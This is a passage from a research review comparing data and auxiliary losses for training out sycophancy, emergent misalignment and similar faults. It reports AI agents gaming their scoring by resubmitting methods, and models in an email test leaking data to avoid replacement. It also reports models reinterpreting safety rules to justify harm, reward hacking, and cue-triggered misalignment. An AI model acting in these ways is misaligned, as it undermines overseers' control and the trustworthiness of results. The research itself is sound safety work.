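The baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another has a geometric mean of 8% and an ordinary average of 32.5%.

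The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which experienced safety researchers submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but none of those cases produced a reported method.

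The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but its check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### Restricting the search

To find out whether the objective or the data mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B under three sets of restrictions. The last two columns give the share of the gap that each winning method closed on two of the benchmarks, feedback questions from SycophancyEval and a test of social sycophancy called ELEPHANT:

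| What the agents could use | Overall score | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, unedited public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus KL self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The teacher in this kind of self-distillation is a frozen copy of the original model, and the added loss pulls the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. When the teacher sees a plain prompt x and the student sees the same prompt with a user's opinion added, x̃, the full loss can take the form

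$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde{x})\big)\big].$$

This is a consistency loss, but it becomes an ordinary drift penalty if both models see the same prompt. The rules allowed either use, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Of the 151 methods in this run that passed the check on general ability, 127 used a KL term.

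Adding self-distillation closed about two thirds of the gap between supervised fine-tuning with any data and the unrestricted search. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the rest to a better teacher. In the unrestricted run, 74% of methods used activation steering, typically to push the teacher's activations away from a sycophantic direction. The student, which was not steered, then learned to match the steered teacher's answers. The winning method worked this way. Steering the teacher improves the training targets without changing the form of the loss, so this last gain is arguably closer to the effect of better data.

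### How much the restricted runs prove

Chen and colleagues call the comparison a case study. It covers one fault in one model, with one search per condition, and they didn't test the winners from the restricted runs on the unseen benchmark.

The two supervised runs show how much luck a search involves. The agents that could use any permitted data had the option of using unedited public data, so a perfect search would have scored at least 6.0%. They reached 4.5%, even though they proposed more methods than the agents in any other run.

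A separate test on the same model and fault gives a rough idea of the noise. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup, such as web access or the shared forum, and the best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. They report that scores varied more across repeats of one condition than between conditions. The 7.7 points credited mainly to steering could therefore easily be chance, though the 14.2 points from self-distillation are more believable.

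The geometric mean also makes the gain look larger. The overall scores imply that the remaining benchmark, SycophancyEval's answer questions, improved by only about 2% to 8% in every run. With an ordinary average, the overall scores would be roughly 15%, 13%, 28% and 36%, so self-distillation would have doubled the result of supervised fine-tuning instead of quadrupling it.

The agents were free to sample the original model's answers to plain prompts and train on them, which has the same average gradient as the KL term in the formula above. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning "cannot express" what self-distillation does, whatever the data, is therefore too strong. But samples are noisier than the KL term. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.7, the word's share in ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. That could make a large difference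 in half an hour of training, so the loss probably helped here, perhaps by making better use of information that the agents could also have supplied as data.

### Data-only successes in the same study

The agents' winning method for deception used only supervised fine-tuning, with carefully designed examples, and closed 82% of the gap in Gemma-2-2B. The model trained on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, and it had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. With only false statements, it might have learned to contradict whatever a prompt asserted. The pairs resolve that ambiguity, as a well-chosen consistency loss also does. Nobody tested whether adding a KL term would have closed more of the gap.

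Chen and colleagues also had an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could create training data but couldn't propose new training methods. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on an automated behavioral audit to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

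For seven of the ten faults, including sycophancy, the size of a method's training set had almost no correlation with its score. This is only an observation about the methods the agents happened to propose, but it suggests that their better datasets were better because of their content rather than their size.

A third possible source of a gain is the benchmark that guides the search. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. When agents optimized against a single test of this, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. On jailbreaks, three teams each optimized against a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods' average change on three other refusal benchmarks was close to zero.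 Someone who compares a new loss with new data on one benchmark may therefore learn only which of them suits that benchmark.

### Teaching the reasons first

The strongest evidence that the gain is due to the data comes from model spec midtraining, the method that gave two models different values after identical fine-tuning. Between a model's original training and its fine-tuning, Li and colleagues train it on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why.

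The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value. One Llama-3.1-8B base model was first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. After fine-tuning on the same chats, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed the values less strongly. The pattern held over four training seeds.

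A more practical test put the model in charge of a company's email. It discovered that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. The fine-tuning data contained only simple one-turn conversations. These are the average rates of harmful behavior:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before midtraining and fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
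| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

In the LessWrong discussion of the work, a member of Li's team explained that these tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help production models. The cheese experiment used the default order, with the documents first.

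Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. Matching its results without the documents took about 40 times as many conversations on Qwen2.5-32B, and 10 to 60 times as many on Qwen3-32B. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without any documents, so a large enough set of demonstrations can apparently replace the documents.

The content of the documents mattered as well as their number. Li and colleagues compared three specs, using equal amounts of training text for each. One contained only rules, one also explained the reasons for the rules, and one split the rules into more detailed ones. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

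### Is midtraining an auxiliary objective?

The document loss isn't an auxiliary objective by the definition used so far, because training doesn't minimize it alongside the main loss, and no weight λ balances the two. It is still next-token cross-entropy on extra text, the same as the text-generation losses that developers add to reward models. If a developer mixed the documents into fine-tuning, the document loss would meet the definition.

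The order matters, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose earlier training leaves the weights at (0.6, 0), so the model's output already depends somewhat on truth. Fine-tuning on the single ambiguous example raises both weights equally and stops at (0.8, 0.2). If the model instead starts at (0, 0.6), the same fine-tuning leads to (0.2, 0.8). On a true claim that the user doubts, the two models give opposite outputs, 0.6 and −0.6, despite identical fine-tuning.

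If we add one unambiguous example, in which the model rejects that true claim to please the user, only the weights (0, 1) fit both examples. Training then reaches them from any starting point. A loss term that stayed active during fine-tuning would still counteract this, but an earlier stage of training can't.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found something very similar in large models. Their models assigned trading crews to voyages. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximized profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time,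 and a profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the opposite motive cut these rates to 13% and 46%, even though the documents had amounted to 190 million tokens. The other 98% of the examples gave no evidence about which motive was right, which helps explain how so few could have this effect. The model now mostly ignored the charter, but it still endorsed it about as often as before when asked about it in conversation.

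The documents' effect also extended only partly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of these results come from single runs.

Baines and colleagues ran another test that bears on the loss. They took a Gemma model trained on the charter documents and trained it further on ambiguous assignments from the same set, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The documents raised charter-following over a control model by 34 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 8 points with reinforcement learning, so their effect depended heavily on the main objective that followed.

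Developers' tests also gave mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and that there was no clear improvement on realistic tests. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on chats that demonstrated the traits. They credit the chats with instilling traits that persisted outside the training distribution.

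Even with these limits, the cheese experiment is cleaner evidence for an effect of the data than the sycophancy searches are for an effect of the loss. Li and colleagues kept the losses, their order and the fine-tuning examples the same and changed only the content of the documents, and the model learned a different value.

### Six objectives on nearly the same data

The opposite experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the objective. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Objective Matters* with harmless tasks, including grade-school mathematics and legal questions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, two kinds of preference optimization, a KL penalty, inoculation prompting, and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag before each prompt. They then tested the models with jailbreaks and with questions that measure narcissism, manipulativeness and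 psychopathy.

With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives differed little in safety. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) or inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of those dark traits. Models trained with the KL penalty or odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) showed almost no change. ORPO itself includes an auxiliary loss, a preference term added to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

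The data weren't quite the same across methods, however. The two preference methods, DPO and ORPO, also trained on unsafe responses as examples of what to avoid. The supervised runs didn't include these responses, and inoculation prompting changed half the prompts. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with and without the KL penalty mostly avoids this problem, because the penalty adds no text. So does comparing DPO with ORPO, because both used unsafe responses. In each pair, only one method prevented the drift in personality, so the extra responses can't be the whole explanation.

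Slower learning might explain the gain, since a model that has changed less has had less opportunity to drift. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Vennemeyer and colleagues also describe the KL penalty's gains in ability as conservative.

The jailbreak results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with the KL penalty, the worst of the six objectives. On the other three tasks, no two objectives differed by more than 1.6 points, about the margin of error. These averages include the short runs, where little difference was expected, but that doesn't explain why the KL penalty did worst.

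### The length of training

The effect of training length can also be mistaken for an effect of the loss. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at regular intervals while training them on insecure code, then looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that version had already acquired 93% of the skill. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model tested, it came from step 8 of 40.

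By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the main test, on average after acquiring only 38.6% of the skill. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. This may be partly because the test includes questions about human safety, which are close to what the training taught. Early stopping still prevented a broader loss of truthfulness in four of six cases.

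Medical advice is therefore a better place than insecure code to look for a benefit that shorter training can't provide. Kaczér and colleagues' results suggest that such a benefit exists, since a light KL penalty halved the spread of misalignment without weakening what the model learned from the medical data. But the safe data they selected did even better, so the benefit needn't come from a loss term. Their models and questions also differed from Schreiber and Goldstein's, and nobody has compared all three remedies in one experiment.

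### A cleaner experiment

A fair test would build up the method one part at a time. For sycophancy, it could use these four conditions:

| Training | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Task data only | |
| Add prompts containing a user's opinion, with the original model's usual responses to them | The effect of extra training on the model's own text |
| Replace those responses with ones the original model gave to the plain prompts | The information in the targets |
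| Replace cross-entropy on those responses with a KL term toward the same model on the same plain prompts | The form of the loss |

The second row is needed because training on a model's own output can change its behavior without any new information, as it did in Africa and Mani's greedy self-training control. All four conditions should use the same trainable weights, number of steps and tuning effort. Researchers should also compare them at equal task performance, since a higher λ and a shorter run can have similar effects. Adding a steered teacher to the last two rows would show whether better targets help equally with either loss.

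The experiment should also vary the number of sampled responses per prompt. Sampling noise falls with the square root of that number, so 16 responses have a quarter of the noise of one. If the KL term's advantage shrinks as the number rises, the loss was mainly a more efficient way to use the same data, whereas if the advantage stays the same, the loss has some other effect.

Running all four conditions with ten seeds at five training lengths would take only about 100 GPU-hours at the scale of Chen and colleagues' experiments, where each run takes about half an hour on one GPU.

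## Do the gains survive tests unlike those used to develop them?

A well-controlled comparison of losses can mislead if none of the test questions resemble the training data, because a model may answer those questions well but misbehave when a prompt looks like its training examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern after three remedies that had seemed to remove emergent misalignment.

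### Misalignment that depends on a cue

The first remedy dilutes the harmful data with good data. The second trains the model on good data afterwards. The third rewrites the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable, either with an inoculation prompt or, in one version, by giving an educational reason for wanting insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code with these remedies. They then asked the eight usual questions, with and without wording that resembled the training prompts:

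| Remedy | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution to 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution to 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Educational reasons in the prompts | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The first three rows are averages over three training seeds, and the last is an average over seven. The cues alone don't explain the results, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding cue, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the educational cue.

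The remedies still helped. In earlier work without any remedy, a coding context raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%, though the cues may have been different. Later training on good conversations worked almost completely, with a rate of 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400. The educational cue also had almost no effect on GPT-4o (0.3%).

Dilution can fail even when the good data closely resemble the bad. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions, but 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions had a marine theme. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any dilution, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them.

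With inoculation prompting, the cues that still triggered the trained behavior were less predictable. After training with an instruction to be malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including ones that asked for honesty. In a second test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. When tested without a system prompt, most models trained with the instruction rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also raised it, and one loosely similar prompt had no effect on some seeds but produced a rate of 90% on others. Restoring the instruction had a smaller effect on general misalignment, which rose from 6% of answers to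 13%.

Training a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, seems to help. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When researchers restored that prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, training on responses with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning text, so the reasoning itself may not be the main cause.

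A remedy based on midtraining has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that resembled the training prompt raised misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, though none had done so before.

### Why ordinary safe data leave a gap

Mai and Kaczér (2026) offer a simple explanation in *ContextLift*. A prompt describes a situation and makes a request. If every training prompt that mentions computer security is paired with a bad answer, the model could learn to link bad answers to either the situation or the request. Ordinary safe examples don't resolve this ambiguity because they never mention security.

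Their remedy takes a sentence about the user's situation from a training prompt and attaches it to an unrelated safe example. For instance, a user worried about security alerts asks for a film character's Instagram account and gets the usual helpful answer. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds and three kinds of bad advice. The cells give the percentages of misaligned answers for security, legal and medical advice, in that order:

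| Data added to the bad advice | General questions | General questions with a cue | Requests for advice in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 / 37.7 / 34.4 | 63.4 / 69.5 / 75.3 | 91.3 / 94.1 / 98.3 |
| Ordinary safe examples | 1.9 / 2.9 / 5.6 | 18.9 / 41.9 / 58.2 | 93.8 / 94.1 / 98.8 |
| Half ordinary, half with a situation attached | 1.2 / 1.7 / 6.0 | 2.6 / 6.1 / 12.8 | 92.9 / 93.9 / 98.6 |

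Both remedies added the same number of examples. Repeating the safe examples without the extra sentence didn't help, but sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit. So a model may need to see good answers after a description of some situation, even one unrelated to the harmful data.

In 74–90% of the remaining bad answers, the model gave bad advice about the situation in the cue instead of answering the question. These answers are arguably not broad misalignment, so a test with cues should count them separately.

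A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Let the strength of misalignment be

$$f = b + w_c c + w_r r,$$

where c is 1 if the prompt mentions the field, and r is 1 if it asks for advice in that field. All three weights start at zero, and the bad advice has c = r = 1 and a target of 1. Gradient descent on the squared error gives:

| Training examples | General question | General question with a cue | Request in the field |
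|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Add safe examples without the cue | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add safe examples with the cue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A drift penalty on neutral prompts would produce the numbers in the second row, because it holds f at zero only where c and r are both zero. A squared drift penalty on the bad advice itself, with λ = 1, would halve every number in the first row, so the cue would still double the misalignment. A consistency loss that matches the original model's answers on prompts with the cue would produce the numbers in the third row. These are only predictions, and real models can do better, as they did with the light KL penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment.

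### Auxiliary losses under the same test

No study appears to have tested a KL penalty with cues like these. Dubiński and colleagues leave out KL penalties and preventive steering, and Mai and Kaczér don't compare their method with any defense that changes the training objective. Kaczér and colleagues did test a KL penalty, but they measured the spread of misalignment with the standard questions. The safe data they selected worked well in their study, but it also needs testing with these cues, because Mai and Kaczér used randomly chosen examples.

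The best direct evidence for a consistency loss is Gautam and colleagues' use of BCT to close the gap left by inoculation prompting. But they applied it after the harmful fine-tuning rather than during it, and they knew the main cue because it was the inoculation prompt. A developer whose data contain unnoticed bad examples wouldn't know which cue to use. Gautam and colleagues also left losses that match activations out of their comparison.

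Biographical facts about a villain can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts containing facts about one villain, with its responses to the same prompts without the facts as targets. They then tested it on facts about 44 people, 43 of them not seen in training. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the identities and preserved its good behavior. A loss on activations in the feed-forward layers also stopped the adoption but made the model's behavior worse. None of the consistency methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

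### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues try to avoid leftover cues by supplying the unwanted trait through weights instead of a prompt. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns from data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits.
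3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

As with preventive steering, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the unwanted trait while something else supplies it. In the test with reckless sports advice in French, the researchers trained the first adapter on 5,000 general conversations rewritten to be severely misaligned. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt, and the two models answered in French about equally often.

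Across all nine setups, the basic method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants use gates, trained weights that adjust the first adapter's strength for each token. They kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The results are too uncertain to say how much any version improves on the best older methods. The first adapter's content matters, because a random adapter of the same size had almost no effect.

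The researchers looked for leftover cues with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the training field. Inoculation prompting left clear cues in all three main setups, while the basic adapter left none. The version with simple gates left weak cues in one setup, and the version that also gates the second adapter left visible cues in two. The researchers chose these setups because inoculation prompting was known to leave cues there, so the comparison may exaggerate its disadvantage.

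Riché and colleagues also had an AI auditor search for harmful behavior in longer conversations, then tried the worst prompts it found on every model. These prompts didn't make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence, since a search can miss a cue. Prompts that openly asked for the unwanted trait could still produce it after every method.

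Some prompts also affect a model that has had no fine-tuning. The researchers therefore propose measuring a cue's strength as

$$\big[m_{\text{trained}}(\text{cue}) - m_{\text{trained}}(\text{neutral})\big] - \big[m_{\text{original}}(\text{cue}) - m_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral})\big],$$

where m is the rate of the unwanted trait. If a cue raises the rate from 2% to 15% in the trained model and from 1% to 3% in the original, its strength is 13 − 2 = 11 percentage points. Any auxiliary loss could use the same measure.

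### Length can look like alignment

Besides using the wrong prompts, a test can lead researchers to credit the wrong property of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, that property was response length. A misaligned Qwen2.5-14B seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, and it stayed well behaved even when the harmful training resumed.

The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and this resistance disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how length produced the effect, so it gives a reason to check other repairs for this problem but doesn't prove that they were illusory.

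An auxiliary loss that uses separate examples of good behavior could easily have the same problem. Suppose a batch contains a harmful answer of 50 tokens and a safe one of 200. If the code averages the loss over all 250 tokens, the safe answer gets 80% of the weight. A researcher might then credit the content of the safe examples, or the form of the loss, for an effect that came from their length.

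The study also gives a reason not to rely on internal measurements alone. The adapter's weights changed direction sharply around step 200, as an earlier study had found, but misalignment didn't rise at the same time. A loss could therefore visibly change a model's internals without changing its behavior.

### Less learning and easier questions

A model that has learned less from harmful data will usually be less misaligned, whatever loss function it was trained with. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time, and searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned.

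On 24 questions, some of these runs scored 16 to 17 points higher for alignment on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest advantage was 1.5 to 4.1 points. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if the largest gap on 24 general questions, 18.8 points, were pure noise, it would fall to about 6.5 on 200. The actual gap was 4.1, so noise could account for all of the apparent advantage.

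The study tested only schedules, on one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out an auxiliary loss doing better. It does show how researchers should test for that, which is to plot alignment against the main training loss, excluding the auxiliary term, for many runs with and without that term. If both sets of runs lie on the same curve, the term has only reduced how much the model learned.

Zhang and colleagues also used a model's activations on the test questions, before any harmful training, to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. An auxiliary loss could therefore look effective just because its test contained few questions likely to draw harmful answers. Comparing models on identical questions removes part of this problem, but if ordinary fine-tuning causes little harm on those questions, the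 test can show little benefit from the loss.

Questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar ways during fine-tuning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly reports that prompts closer in activation space to the inoculation prompt brought back more of the suppressed behavior. Researchers could use activation similarity to choose difficult test prompts instead of guessing.

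### What a convincing test would include

Researchers need to test a remedy with several seeds because it can fail occasionally. Inoculation failed in one of Dubiński and colleagues' ten runs with the Hitler data, and they excluded that run from their later analysis. If a method fails 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed and a 35% chance that ten will. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That many runs is practical for small models, and for large ones researchers can at least report each run separately.

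Researchers should test a method in domains unrelated to its training data and to the benchmark that guided its design. Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection method failed on other tests of the same fault. Harmful compliance rose in nearly all of Africa and Mani's runs, even where the fault they had induced became less common. Researchers should also measure the behavior itself, since Google's small training run reduced talk of reward hacking while signs of actual hacking increased.

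Tests should also include prompts that resemble the training data, with equally long cues on everyday subjects as a control. These tests need many answers, because a model that gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent tries could still have a true rate of almost 0.4%, about the rate that remained after later training on good conversations. Repeated answers to the same few questions are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger in practice.

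A matched-data control trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the same prompts and targets as the auxiliary loss. It should also match the response lengths and any cues. Otherwise, a benefit like the one Mai and Kaczér got from rearranging data could look like an effect of the loss.

The last check is to keep training after removing the auxiliary term. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) used a KL loss to teach a model narrow misalignment without general misalignment. However, the general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, so further training on the same data might lead the model back to it. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments, though, a penalty applied only in the first epoch still limited the unwanted trait two epochs later. Researchers should continue training on both the original task and unrelated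 harmless data, then repeat the tests with cues. They should do the same with a model that never had the auxiliary loss, because ordinary instruction data can also weaken safety training.
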